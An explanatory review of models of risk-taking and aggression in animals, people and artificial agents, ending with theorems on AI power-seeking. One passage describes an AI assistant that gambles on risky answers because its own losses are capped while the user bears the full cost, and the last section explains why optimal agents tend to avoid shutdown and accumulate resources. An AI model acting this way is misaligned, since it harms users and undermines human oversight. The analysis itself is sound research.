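| Average reserves at dusk | Survival with the constant option | Survival with the variable option | Effect of gambling (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
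| 6 | 0% | 2.3% | +2.3 |
| 9 | 0% | 30.9% | +30.9 |
| 11 | 100% | 69.1% | −30.9 |
| 14 | 100% | 97.7% | −2.3 |

The choice between gambling and playing safe matters a great deal to an animal that expects to end the day close to 10 units. An animal that expects to end at 6 will probably die whichever it chooses, and one that expects to end at 14 will probably live. Natural selection therefore puts little pressure on either of them to choose correctly. Either may gamble, play safe or show no preference, so the most deprived agents do not necessarily take the most risks.

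This revision explains many of the failures, but it also makes the rule harder to refute, because a researcher can attribute almost any negative result to the animals being too far from the threshold. To test the rule fairly, researchers have to establish in advance where the threshold lies and how close each animal is to it.

Some animals avoid variable food for reasons that have little to do with survival. De Agrò and colleagues trained black garden ants to associate one scent with a sugar solution of constant strength (0.55) and another with a solution that alternated between weak (0.1) and strong (1.0). The ants had gone four days without food, yet 58 of 64 chose the constant scent. When the experimenters raised the strong solution to 1.5, making the variable option better on average, 75% still chose the constant one.

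The researchers suggest that ants, like many animals, perceive ratios instead of absolute differences, so the drop from 0.55 to 0.1 seems much larger to them than the rise from 0.55 to 1.0. When the experimenters used 0.3 for the constant solution and 0.1 and 0.9 for the variable one, making the drop and the rise equal as ratios, the ants had no clear preference. The explanation isn't complete, because ants also had no clear preference in a test where the variable option should have seemed better. Worker ants also share food with a colony, which protects each of them from a bad trip. Even so, an observer could easily mistake this effect of perception for a response to reserves.

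*A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023) concludes that biologists still lack a simple general account that fits the evidence. It lists experiments in which rats, pigeons, macaques and people preferred the variable option. Among Siberian jays, breeding birds preferred high variance while unrelated subordinates preferred low variance, so lower-ranking animals do not always take more risks.

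An animal may also face more than one threshold. In an example adapted from Houston and Rosenström, an animal needs 6 units to survive and 10 to survive and breed today. Survival alone has a value of 5, and survival with breeding has a value of 7. If the animal takes a guaranteed 8 units, the value is 5. If it takes an equal chance of 6 or 10 units, the average value is 6, because it survives either way and sometimes breeds. If it takes an equal chance of 4 or 12, the average value is only 3.5, because it dies half the time. A well-fed animal that lacks the resources to reproduce may therefore take moderate risks, although it has no reason to risk starving.

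### Having more to lose

Asset protection is the principle that individuals with more to lose should take fewer risks. The asset is an animal's expected future reproduction, which may be large even when its energy reserves are small. *Recent models for adaptive personality differences* (Dingemanse and Wolf, 2010) reviews models in which animals with poor prospects of future reproduction are consistently bolder and more aggressive than animals with good ones.

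Suppose a risky act adds one offspring now but carries a 20% chance of death. An animal that expects 10 more offspring in its life would lose 2 on average by taking the risk, so it should refuse. One that expects only 3 more would lose 0.6 and should accept. The gain and the average loss are equal for an animal that expects 5 more. Grafen's desperado is an extreme case, an animal that expects almost no more offspring because it cannot get a territory.

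This argument assumes that the act brings the same benefit and danger to both animals. If a stronger animal is less likely to die in a fight, it may take more risks even though it has more to lose. The difference between bold and cautious animals may also fade. Dingemanse and Wolf describe models in which bold animals that survive accumulate assets from taking risks, which then gives them reason to be careful. In other models, risky acts bring offspring now while caution brings offspring later, and the initial difference persists.

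Caution can also evolve without any difference in reserves. In simulations by Hintze and colleagues, risk aversion evolved in small populations. Suppose one animal leaves either no offspring or two, with equal chance, while every other animal leaves exactly one. In a population of two, the risk-taker's share of the next generation is either zero or two-thirds, an average of one-third, whereas playing safe would give it half. In a population of 100, its average share is 1/101 instead of 1/100, a difference of only about 1%. This is one reason population size matters: in a small population, an extra offspring noticeably increases the total number competing, so it adds less to its parent's share. Two simulated populations with identical food supplies may therefore evolve different attitudes to risk because one is smaller.

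### The desperation threshold

An agent just above a survival threshold has a great deal to lose, while an agent below it may have almost nothing to lose. De Courson and Nettle (2021), in *Why do inequality and deprivation produce high crime and low trust?*, built this difference into a model in which agents can take from one another. Agents choose again and again between three actions:

| Action | Change in resources |
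|---|---|
| Forage alone | 0 |
| Cooperate | +0.2 if nobody in the group exploits, −1 if somebody does |
| Exploit a cooperating group | +5 with probability 2/3, −10 with probability 1/3 |

Exploitation gains nothing on average, so it is no better than foraging alone and worse than successful cooperation. But agents also receive a fixed penalty each time they end a step with resources below the desperation threshold of zero. Ignoring the model's small random changes, an agent at −3 stays at −3 if it forages alone and reaches −2.8 at best if it cooperates. If it exploits others, it has a two-thirds chance of reaching +2. Getting caught would take it to −13, but the immediate penalty would be the same as at −3.

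An agent with reserves of 0.5 should usually forage alone, even among fairly trustworthy partners, because one betrayal would push it below the threshold. An agent with reserves of 20 can withstand a betrayal, so it should cooperate if its group is free of exploiters more than 83% of the time. These agents face the same opportunities and differ only in their reserves.

Doubling the punishment from 10 to 20 makes exploitation lose 3.3 units on average, but exploitation remains the best choice for a desperate agent. Harsher punishment can even increase exploitation, because an agent that gets caught falls so far below the threshold that it has to keep exploiting others. Raising the chance of punishment deters exploitation somewhat better. When De Courson and Nettle made punishment so mild or so rare that exploitation paid on average, both very poor and very rich agents exploited others, while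 those in the middle did not. The poor did it because they needed the resources, and the rich because they could withstand the punishment. Need therefore predicts aggression best when aggression loses resources on average.

The distribution of resources can matter as much as the total. De Courson and Nettle simulated populations of 500 agents that always began with an average of 5.5 units each. When the standard deviation was 3, about 3% of agents began below the threshold, and cooperation spread until almost everyone had enough. When it was 4, about 8% began below the threshold; trust collapsed and cooperation disappeared.

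de Courson, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2023), in *Why is violence high and persistent in deprived communities?*, added the option of being ready to fight back. Agents that choose it gain a reputation for toughness, so exploiters prefer other targets, but they may be injured in fights. Agents below the threshold still try to take from others. Agents just above it tend to choose violence, because they cannot afford to lose what they have. In the terms used here, the poorest agents are expansionist and the slightly better-off are defensive.

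In this model, once more than about 3% of the population was desperate, every agent was either exploiting others or ready to fight. Most of the violent agents were therefore not desperate. Agents that were ready to fight diverted exploiters to the remaining peaceful agents without stopping them, which gave those peaceful agents a reason to become violent too. Some populations stayed violent after poverty had fallen, because any agent that gave up its reputation for toughness would have become everyone's target. An agent's own reserves predict whether it will steal, but the number of desperate agents around it better predicts whether it will be ready to fight.

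### Tests on people

In *Desperation and inequality increase stealing* (2023), Radkani, Holton and colleagues turned the desperation model into an online game and ran four experiments with about 1,000 adults in the UK and the US. Players could cooperate, work alone or steal from others, and their points became money at the end. Some players lost money for every round they spent below a threshold.

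In the third experiment, players started with 180, 190 or 200 points, assigned at random. A theft either gained 10 points or lost 15 or 30, with equal chance, so it lost points on average. When 200 was a threshold with a financial penalty, being below it more than tripled the odds of stealing. When there was no penalty for being below 200, it made no difference. This is good evidence that the threshold caused the extra theft, since having fewer points did not increase theft without it.

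Other predictions had less support. Harsher punishment seemed to reduce stealing somewhat, and players facing a threshold showed no sign of being less sensitive to it. In the fourth experiment, Radkani and colleagues gave some groups unequal starting points. Inequality had no clear effect on theft across the whole game. In the first four rounds, before the groups converged, it roughly doubled the odds of stealing where there was a threshold, but the researchers had not planned that analysis, and trust did not fall.

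Thresholds are harder to find in ordinary life. *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking* (de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle, 2025) draws on monthly surveys of 472 French and British adults. Participants chose between a 50% chance of €800 and a certain amount from €100 to €700. If a desperation threshold exists, risk-taking should fall as people get poorer and then rise again among the very poorest.

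The researchers found this V-shape when they measured resources by people's own sense of how likely they were to lose their home, job or basic security, and fitted two straight lines that met at a turning point. A smooth curve did not show it, and a measure based on income and unavoidable bills showed no clear rise in risk-taking among the poorest. The evidence that risk-taking varied more among the poor was stronger. Among the answers with the lowest 5% of subjective resources, 12% showed strong risk-taking and 24% refused every gamble, compared with 6% and 17% in the full sample. Studies that compare only the averages of rich and poor would miss this split. The gambles were hypothetical and could not hurt anyone, so they measure willingness to take risks, not willingness to steal.

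### An agent whose losses stop at zero

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, studied the same problem for software agents with a limited budget. They used a survival bandit. A bandit problem, named after the slot machine, is a repeated choice between actions with uncertain rewards. In a survival bandit, rewards also change the agent's budget, and the agent has to stop when its budget reaches zero. The budget after step *t* is

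*b*ₜ = *b*ₜ₋₁ + max(−*b*ₜ₋₁, *R*),

where *R* is the reward at that step. An agent with a budget of 10 that receives a reward of −20 ends with 10 − 10 = 0. It has lost only 10, because it had no more to lose. From the agent's point of view, its real reward is therefore the clipped reward max(−*b*, *R*), which can never be worse than losing its whole budget.

The agent tries to maximise its total reward over a fixed number of rounds, called the horizon. Nothing in this goal tells it to seek or avoid risk. The value of holding budget *b* at step *t* is

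*v*ₜ(*b*) = E[max(−*b*, *R*)] + Σ P(*b*′) *v*ₜ₊₁(*b*′),

where the sum covers every possible next budget *b*′ above zero. The expected clipped reward is the limited-liability part of the value, and it encourages gambling because the agent doesn't bear the full cost of a disaster. The sum is the survival part, and it encourages caution because an agent that stops earns nothing in later rounds.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues illustrate this with an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. If satisfaction runs out, the user ends the conversation. The assistant has three ways to reply.

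| Reply | Possible rewards | Average reward | Average at a budget of 10 | Chance of continuing at a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 | 90% |
| Very detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 | 95% |

If the assistant bore every loss in full, it would give the moderate answer. With a budget of 10 and one round left, it gives the very detailed answer, because a loss of 100 is now no worse for it than a loss of 20. The user still suffers the full loss of 100. A larger penalty would not change the assistant's choice, much as harsher punishment fails to deter a desperate agent in De Courson and Nettle's model.

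The choice changes again if many rounds remain. Suppose, for simplicity, that staying in the conversation is worth another 700 points whatever the budget. Asking for more detail is then worth 701 points, the very detailed answer 674 and the moderate answer 638, so the assistant should ask for more detail and build up the user's satisfaction slowly. Once its budget is above 20, it can survive one moderate answer that goes badly. As the budget grows further, it eventually goes back to choosing the reply with the highest average reward.

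Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove general versions of these results. An agent with a large enough budget is risk-neutral, meaning it chooses the action with the highest average reward. The budget needed falls as the end approaches, because fewer losses can still occur. An agent with a low budget and a long horizon chooses the action most likely to keep it going, provided the better chance of survival makes up for the lost reward. An agent with a low budget and a short horizon gambles, choosing the action with the best possible gains regardless of the possible losses.

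Low reserves alone therefore do not determine whether an agent will gamble. The hungry bird gambles because it must reach 10 units by nightfall. The assistant near the end of its conversation has no target to reach, but it gambles because its losses are capped. An agent with low reserves should be careful if it is still safe and has a long future ahead.

These theorems assume a single resource, known probabilities and an agent that plans perfectly. The agent also has no rivals, so the model does not distinguish a harmless gamble from an attack.

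### Language models and the two coins

The researchers also gave language models a small game. The player starts with $1 and each round chooses either a silver coin, which always pays $1, or a golden coin, which is equally likely to win or lose $10. The game ends if the player runs out of money. The golden coin's average payoff is zero if the player must pay losses in full, but a player with $1 can lose only $1.

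In a three-round game, a player that starts with gold and then plays perfectly ends with $6.88 on average, compared with $6.50 for one that starts with silver. In a ten-round game, a player that always chooses silver ends with $11, while one that starts with gold averages about $10 even if it plays perfectly afterwards. A good planner should therefore start with gold in the short game and silver in the long one.

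When told to take as much time as they needed, three models that reason at length before answering (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet) did this. When told to answer quickly, all three chose silver in the short game. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which lack extended reasoning, chose silver in both games. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present these results as qualitative illustrations and did not run the repeated trials needed to estimate how often each model would gamble.

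The transcripts also give reason for caution about why the models chose as they did. In the ten-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right coin but overlooked the cap on losses that makes gambling attractive. It counted a loss on the golden coin as a full $10, although the player had only $1. It accounted for the cap correctly in the three-round game, so at least one model could work out, without being told to like risk, that a small budget made a poor bet worthwhile.

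### When a gamble is an attack

Risk-taking becomes aggression only when attacking is the high-variance option. Suppose the bird has a rival, and gathering always yields 8 units while attacking the rival yields 4 or 12 with equal chance. A bird that needs 10 units should attack, and one that needs 6 should gather. Now suppose the rival is weak and always gives up 8 units when attacked, while gathering yields 4 or 12. The bird that needs 10 units should now gather, and the one that needs 6 should attack.

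| Units needed by nightfall | If attacking is the gamble | If gathering is the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Attack | Gather |
| 6 | Gather | Attack |

A hungry bird chooses the more variable option, whether that is attacking a rival or foraging. Which option is more variable depends on how well the rival can defend itself and how reliable the food is. In the state-dependent Hawk-Dove game, hungry animals attack because fighting offers them an escape from starvation, but that result does not apply where robbery is safe and foraging is uncertain.

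Defence can also reduce variance in an agent's resources. In de Courson and colleagues' model of violence, agents just above the threshold risk injury to make their resources more secure. Their aversion to risking resources makes them more violent, so a test that measured only their willingness to take financial gambles would wrongly classify them as peaceful.

An agent may attack because it expects to earn more on average that way, even if it dislikes risk, so an attack does not prove that the attacker wanted risk. Houston and Rosenström make a similar point about chimpanzees that hunt for meat. The returns from hunting vary widely, but nobody has shown that chimpanzees prefer hunting to a certain supply of the same average amount of meat. They may hunt because it brings in more of what they want.

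The stealing experiments leave this question partly open. Theft was the only action that could lift a player back above the threshold in a single large step, so players who wanted to gamble had to do so at someone else's expense. An experimenter could test whether players also wanted to harm others by adding a lottery with the same gains, losses and probabilities as theft but no victim. If desperate players switched to the lottery, their stealing would have come from a need for variance, not a desire to harm others.

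## Replication limits: when a rival's loss becomes a gain

In the stealing games, a thief gained what the victim lost. An attacker can also benefit without taking anything if agents compete for a limited number of places.

Suppose three agents each produce 10 offspring. If there is room for all of them, each agent does equally well whether its rivals have 10 offspring or 5. Biologists call an agent's own number of offspring its absolute fitness. Now suppose the next generation has only 6 places, filled at random from the 30 offspring. Each agent produced a third of the offspring, so it can expect 2 places. Its success now depends on its share of the total, which is its relative fitness.

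One agent then attacks another, which leaves the attacker with 9 offspring instead of 10 and the victim with 5. If there is room for all the offspring, the attacker has only lost one. If there are only 6 places, drawn at random among the 24 offspring, the attacker can expect 2.25 places instead of 2, and the victim 1.25. The third agent, which did nothing, still has 10 offspring and can expect 2.5 places, so each agent gains more from an attack between the other two than from making one itself.

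### How the number of rivals matters

In general, let N agents each have fitness *w*. An attack costs the attacker *c* and one victim *d*. The attacker is left with *w* − *c*, while the other agents average *w* − *d*/(N − 1), because the victim's loss is spread over all N − 1 of them. The attacker comes out ahead of that average if

*c* < *d*/(N − 1).

The same condition determines whether the attacker's share of the total, (*w* − *c*)/(N*w* − *c* − *d*), rises above 1/N.

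If the victim loses 1 unit, an attacker in a group of 3 gains relative to the others' average as long as it loses less than 0.5 itself. In a group of 101, it must lose less than 0.01. Agents in a large population therefore have little reason to harm one rival at random. Group size makes no difference, however, if an attack harms every rival equally, as poisoning a shared water supply might. If each rival loses *d*, their average falls by *d*, and the attacker gains relative to them whenever its own loss, *c*, is less than *d*.

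In 1988 the economist Mark Schaffer used this comparison to define stability in a finite population. A strategy is stable if a single agent that departs from it cannot get a higher payoff than the average of those that keep to it. Peaceful behaviour is therefore unstable if agents can make an attack that satisfies the inequality above. In an infinite population, a single attack has no effect on the average, so a departure succeeds only if it raises the agent's own payoff.

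### Spite or selfishness?

The biologist W. D. Hamilton reached the same inequality through genetics. Under Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours a social behaviour if

−*C* + *RB* > 0,

where *C* is the cost to the actor, *B* is the benefit to the recipient and *R* is their relatedness. Spite harms both of them, so *C* is positive and *B* is negative. The rule can then hold only if *R* is negative, meaning that the recipient is genetically less similar to the actor than average.

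*Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* (Patel, West and Biernaskie, 2020) shows how a small population can produce negative relatedness. Relatedness is measured against the population's average similarity to the actor. If that average includes the actor, which is identical to itself, everyone else falls below it. For example, if three agents share no genes, the average similarity to any one of them is 1/3, so that agent's relatedness to a rival is (0 − 1/3)/(1 − 1/3) = −1/2. In a population of N, relatedness to a rival is −1/(N − 1). Under Hamilton's rule with *B* = −*d*, harming a rival is therefore favoured when *c* < *d*/(N − 1).

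However, Patel and colleagues argue that such harm is selfish. The cost *c* counts the offspring the attacker fails to produce but leaves out the places it gains when competition falls. The attacker in the three-agent example produced one fewer offspring but could expect more of its offspring to survive. True spite would leave the attacker with fewer surviving offspring. Natural selection can favour spite only if the attacker harms less related individuals in a way that benefits closer relatives. Clear examples of spite are extremely rare, according to *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, partly because researchers struggle to rule out a later benefit to the attacker.

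An agent can be selfishly aggressive without recognising its relatives or being short of anything. Patel and colleagues illustrate this with "super-territories", which are larger than their owners need. In the model they re-examine, each extra unit of land lowers the owner's fertility by *a*, but it also deprives neighbours of resources and so reduces the number of young competing for space. The stable territory size is 1/(*aN*), where *N* is the population size. If *a* is 0.05, this is 2 units in a population of 10 and 1 unit in a population of 20. This is expansionist aggression, in which an owner that already has enough land takes more from its neighbours to reduce competition.

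### The scale of competition

N is the number of agents competing for the same places, which may be far smaller than the number alive. If a million insects compete in separate groups of five, each faces four rivals, and selection favors an attack if the attacker loses less than a quarter of what the victim loses. According to *Spiteful soldiers and sex ratio conflict* (2006), Hamilton at first thought that negative relatedness would matter only in very small populations. Gardner and West (2004), in *Spite and the scale of competition*, found that earlier models in which spite evolved had often assumed local competition without stating it, and concluded that the conditions for spite were less restrictive than biologists had thought.

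In *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas Aeruginosa*, Inglis, Roberts and colleagues (2011) varied whether bacterial strains competed locally or globally. Spiteful strains did better under local competition, and because the researchers set the scale of competition themselves, it probably caused the difference. Spiteful strains also did better when relatedness within patches was intermediate than when it was high.

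Local competition can also remove the restraint that relatives would otherwise show each other. Here *a* is now the proportion of competition that takes place among neighbours, from 0 to 1. If a helper loses 1 unit and its relative gains 5, the benefit that remains after the extra competition is 5 − 4*a*. When *a* is 0, natural selection favours helping if relatedness is above 0.2. When *a* is 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.33. When *a* is 1, relatedness would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. Selection doesn't favour helping in that case because whatever one relative gains, equally close relatives lose. Sparing a brother in a fight is a form of help, so selection doesn't favour that either.

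### Fighting in fig wasps

The wingless males of many fig wasp species mate inside the fig where they developed, so their competition for mates is completely local. In some species the males have armoured bodies and use their huge mandibles to cut off rivals' legs and heads, while in others they do not fight at all. In *Cooperation and Competition between Relatives*, West, Pen and Griffin describe a test of whether relatedness explains the difference. When only one female lays eggs in a fig, all the males are brothers. They should fight less than unrelated males if kinship restrains them, but just as much if local competition cancels the effect of relatedness.

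The test covered 25 species. Researchers scored males' injuries on a scale where a lost antenna counted as 0.5 and a lost head as 8. They estimated relatedness from the sex ratio, since mothers produce a smaller proportion of sons when fewer mothers share a fig. After allowing for the species' common ancestry, they found no significant relationship between injury and relatedness, with relatedness accounting for about 6% of the variation. The number of females in a fruit accounted for 28%, and males had worse injuries where there were fewer females to mate with. The result for severe injuries alone was in the same direction but less certain.

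Scarce matings therefore predicted fighting better than relatedness did. But the test compared species that may differ in other ways, and it relied on an indirect estimate of relatedness. Cook, Reuter and colleagues point out in *Fighting in fig wasps* that brothers may not fight each other, either because they never share a fig or because they avoid fighting when they do. Relatedness may also have an effect that a straight line would miss, such as the peak reported in *Male–male aggression peaks at intermediate relatedness in a social spider mite*.

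Crowding has two opposing effects on such contests. Males meet more often, but each victory is worth less because other males can mate during the fight and the winner still has many rivals left. In *Lethal Male Combat of Anastatus japonicus*, a study of another parasitic wasp, the extra encounters mattered more, so higher male density led to more fights and deaths. Males fed on honey also dominated starved ones in fights.

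### The nest-site lottery

In a large population, a shortage of places can make fighting less common. Argasinski and Broom (2013), in *The nest site lottery*, model an environment with K nest sites. Each newborn tries one site at random, and it survives if the site is free and dies if it is occupied. If *n* adults occupy sites, a newborn survives with probability 1 − *n*/K. The population changes at the rate

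d*n*/d*t* = *n*[*b*(1 − *n*/K) − *m*],

where *b* is births per adult and *m* is the adult death rate.

Suppose there are 1,000 sites, *b* is 0.5 and *m* is 0.1. The population settles at 800. In each unit of time, the adults produce 400 newborns and 80 adults die, so five newborns compete for each site that becomes free.

The lottery changes which kind of animal succeeds. When almost every site is empty, a faster-breeding type with a birth rate of 0.9 and a death rate of 0.3 grows at 0.6 per unit of time, while these slower breeders grow at 0.4. Once 800 sites are occupied, only a fifth of newborns survive, so the slow breeders exactly replace themselves and the fast ones decline at a rate of 0.12. Argasinski and Broom show that selection in a full population favours the type with the most newborns per adult death. The slow breeders have 5 and the fast ones have 3. A behaviour that increases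 both births and adult deaths may therefore spread while a population is growing and disappear when it fills up.

The animals in this lottery do not fight. Argasinski, Rudnicki and Szczelina (2026), in *Instant cost and delayed reward*, combine it with the Hawk-Dove game. The winner of a contest gets enough food for F newborns, and the loser of a fight between two Hawks dies with probability *d*. At equilibrium, the share of Hawks is

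(1 − *n*/K) × F/*d*.

Here F/*d* corresponds to V/C in the classic game, and the lottery adds the first factor. A shortage of sites makes the prize less valuable because most of the resulting newborns will die, but it doesn't make fights less dangerous.

Suppose a prize feeds 2 newborns and losing a fight is always fatal. In the classic game, every animal would play Hawk. If 90% of sites are occupied, only 20% would.

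But the population can also settle in a much more violent state. When Hawks kill adults, they free sites, which improves newborns' chances of survival and makes the prize worth more. Suppose in the same example that other causes kill 8% of adults per round and all births come from contests. If population size adjusts quickly, a population that starts with fewer than 80% Hawks settles at 20% Hawks, with 90% of sites occupied. One that starts above 80% ends up entirely Hawk, with 42% of sites occupied. Argasinski and Broom (2013), in *Background fitness, eco-evolutionary feedbacks and the Hawk-Dove game*, describe this kind of threshold. Populations with the same food and number of sites can therefore differ greatly in violence because they started with different shares of Hawks.

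These results depend on the assumption that crowding kills newborns. If it instead kills adults at the same rate whatever their strategy, and the young mature without delay, the share of Hawks returns to F/*d*.

They also depend on the contest being over food. In the owner-intruder game in *Replicator dynamics for the game theoretic selection models based on state* (2019), homeless animals inspect nest sites and may fight the owners for them. The site itself is the prize, so a shortage of sites does not reduce its value. If 200 intruders each inspect one of 1,000 sites at random, an owner has roughly a one in five chance of meeting one, and doubling the number of intruders roughly doubles that risk. A full environment also leaves intruders with fewer places to go, which makes them more like Grafen's desperados.

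### A cap, a cost per copy and a lottery

Three kinds of replication limit lead to different predictions about who attacks and when. The table assumes that agents try to increase their number of surviving copies.

| Limit | What an attacker gains from a rival's death | When attacks should be most common | Likely attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food cost for each copy | Food the rival held or would have eaten | When food is scarce | Agents that need more food to reproduce |
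| Cap on the population | A chance to fill the vacancy | When the population is full, even if food is plentiful | Agents with enough reserves to reproduce at once |
| Lottery for newborns | Slightly better odds for everyone's young | When many places are free and a prize produces many survivors | Agents competing for food, whatever their reserves |

A population cap can reverse the usual prediction that hunger makes agents more aggressive. A well-fed agent needs only a vacancy to reproduce, so it can gain from a rival's death, while a starving agent lacks the energy to reproduce even when a vacancy opens.

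The strength of this incentive depends on who fills the vacancy. Suppose a world has a cap of 60 and holds 60 agents, all ready to reproduce. If one kills another and the 59 survivors are equally likely to fill the place, the attacker gains an average of 1/59 of an offspring, which is *d*/(N − 1) again, with *d* equal to 1. If the attacker can reproduce before anyone else acts, it gains a whole offspring. The order in which agents act, which a programmer might choose without much thought, could therefore make killing 59 times as valuable.

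### Simulations in which agents reproduce

Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that could harvest, attack and reproduce on a grid of 2,500 tiles. Each agent ate 1 unit of food per step and lived for at most 50 steps. In the version without mating, an agent of fertile age could reproduce if it had more than 20 units of food and an empty tile nearby, and it gave 10 units to its offspring. Two hits killed a victim, and the attacker took half of the victim's food.

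Each agent's reward was the number of living agents that carried its genes, including itself, so it measured absolute success. The death of an unrelated rival did not directly increase this reward. It helped only by giving the attacker food or by leaving more food or space for its family.

The simulation began with five families, each with a different gene, and the researchers tracked population size, births, lifespan and attacks during training. At first the agents learned to survive and to attack members of other families whenever they met. As they got better at gathering food, they began to reproduce and relatives met more often. Violence within families peaked, then fell quickly as agents learned to recognise their kin. Later, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed food to the next generation. When Abrantes and colleagues prevented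 one family's members from attacking each other at this stage, that family ended up smaller.

Violence within families therefore rose while the agents were getting better at finding food. Crowding is a plausible cause, but the agents' skills and family sizes were changing at the same time, so the experiment does not isolate its effect. Food was the main limit on reproduction. A food tile produced 0.15 units per step, so even if every tile had grown food, the grid could have supported only about 375 agents, and most of it would still have been empty.

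*Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) describes a stricter population limit. Its world had 10,000 tiles and a cap of 2,500 agents, and no agent could reproduce while the population was at the cap. An agent also needed 85 units of energy to reproduce and spent 30 on each birth. The agents did not learn during their lives. Each offspring inherited a slightly altered copy of its parent's neural network, and behaviour evolved because some agents survived and reproduced more than others.

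Agents could not attack, but they could give another agent 20 units of energy, the amount in one plant. The researchers made life harder for infants by reducing the energy they got from food, making their attempts to eat fail more often, or making their attempts to move fail more often. They ran 20 simulations for each setting. The more an infant's lifespan depended on being fed, the more feeding evolved and the more parents directed it at their own young. The estimated benefit of being fed accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the amount of feeding. The relationship weakened when agents could not recognise their offspring, and weakened further when the young appeared at random locations instead of beside their parents.

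This is good evidence that help for kin can evolve in a population with a cap, even when it disadvantages the helper. The agents couldn't attack each other, so we can't tell from this whether the cap would also have encouraged attacks.

Neither study varied the replication limit alone. Abrantes and colleagues kept the food requirement for each birth constant in the version without mating, and Taylor-Davies and colleagues kept the cap at 2,500. In *A Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017), learning predators could breed, but starved if they caught too little prey. In one experiment, the researchers kept the number of predators constant by making them immortal, then changed the type of prey. This separated the effect of food from that of population size, but the researchers measured how often predators hunted in groups, not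 whether they attacked rivals.

Even with an attack action, a single cap of 2,500 agents would test relative competition only weakly. Harming one random rival would benefit the attacker only if the attacker lost less than 1/2,499 of what the victim lost. Dividing the same population into 500 groups, each with its own cap of five, would raise that fraction to one quarter. An experimenter could keep food per agent and the number of encounters the same, and make attacks yield no food. If attacks were then more common in the small groups, competition for places under the cap would be the likely cause.

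## Theorems on power-seeking and what they say about resources

The agents in the models so far want specific things, such as food, money or offspring. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that highly capable AI systems would try to keep running and amass resources almost regardless of their goals, because both would help them achieve those goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals will find the same means useful and so are likely to pursue them. If the thesis is right, an agent has a reason to take resources even when it isn't hungry or short of room to reproduce. Several researchers have tried to prove versions of the thesis.

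### Measuring power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. A goal here is a reward function, which assigns a reward to every state of the world. The power an agent has in state *s* is

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)],

where R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, V(*s*, γ) is the highest discounted total the agent could earn from there, and E is the average over possible goals. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves out the reward for where the agent already is, which it cannot influence. The factor (1 − γ)/γ puts the result on the same scale as a single reward.

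Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to A, which it can never leave. The right path leads to a junction, from which it must go on to B, C or D and stay there. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1.

At A the agent collects the same reward forever, so V − R is γR(A)/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves R(A), so POWER at A is the average of R(A), 1/2. At the junction the agent can pick the best of three end states, so the same calculation gives a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three random numbers. With *n* end states it would be *n*/(*n* + 1).

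With these rewards, going right is better for a fraction 1/2 + γ/4 of all goals. That is 50% at γ = 0, where only the next reward counts, 62.5% at γ = 0.5 and 72.5% at γ = 0.9. When γ is low, the agent gains little from the extra options because it discounts the end states heavily, and the junction itself is no more likely than A to have a high reward.

### What "most reward functions" means

These percentages depend on how the rewards were drawn. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that would hold for any goals an agent was likely to have, and they got it by counting rearrangements.

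An agent patient enough to care only about its long-run average reward heads for the end state with the highest reward. Rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 1 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The agent goes left in the 6 cases where A gets the 10, and right in the other 18. Any four different numbers give the same split, so rearranging them produces three times as many goals that favour going right as going left.

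An option is better for "most reward functions" if, for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour that option as favour the alternative. The argument works when the larger branch contains a copy of the smaller one, meaning that we can relabel the states so that the agent can do anything in the larger branch that it could do in the smaller one.

This is a count of possible goals, so it does not show which ones designers will choose. A reward function that a company has refined for years counts the same as a random rearrangement of it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others.

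The theorems' main application is to shutdown. An agent that has been switched off stays in one state, while a running agent can usually reach many. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward should therefore avoid being switched off. The same reasoning applies to staying alive in Pac-Man, even though most of the reward functions considered do not resemble the game's score. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient agents also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

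### When more POWER is a detour

The claim that agents with optimal policies seek POWER is not true by definition. Turner and colleagues show this with a case in which one option has a POWER of 3/4 and the other 2/3, but the option with more POWER is the better choice for only a third of goals.

These numbers come from a simple map. An agent can go to a depot or straight to a crossroads. At the depot it can stay forever or continue to the crossroads. From the crossroads it goes to B or C and stays there. An agent at the depot can end up in three places, so its POWER is close to 3/4 if it is patient. An agent at the crossroads can end up in only two, which gives 2/3. But if B or C is the best place for its goal, the agent gets there sooner by skipping the depot. It should visit the depot only if the depot is the best place to stay, which is true for one goal in three.

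POWER is an average over possible goals, but an agent has only one goal, so a resource that would be useful for many purposes may still not be worth collecting. The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, so hoarding resources would only slow it down.

### Taking and trading

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models resources explicitly, whereas POWER does not measure food, money or energy directly. The model divides the universe into regions and has a single agent that can act in all of them. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and maximises the total. Its actions can use up or produce resources, and some require particular resources.

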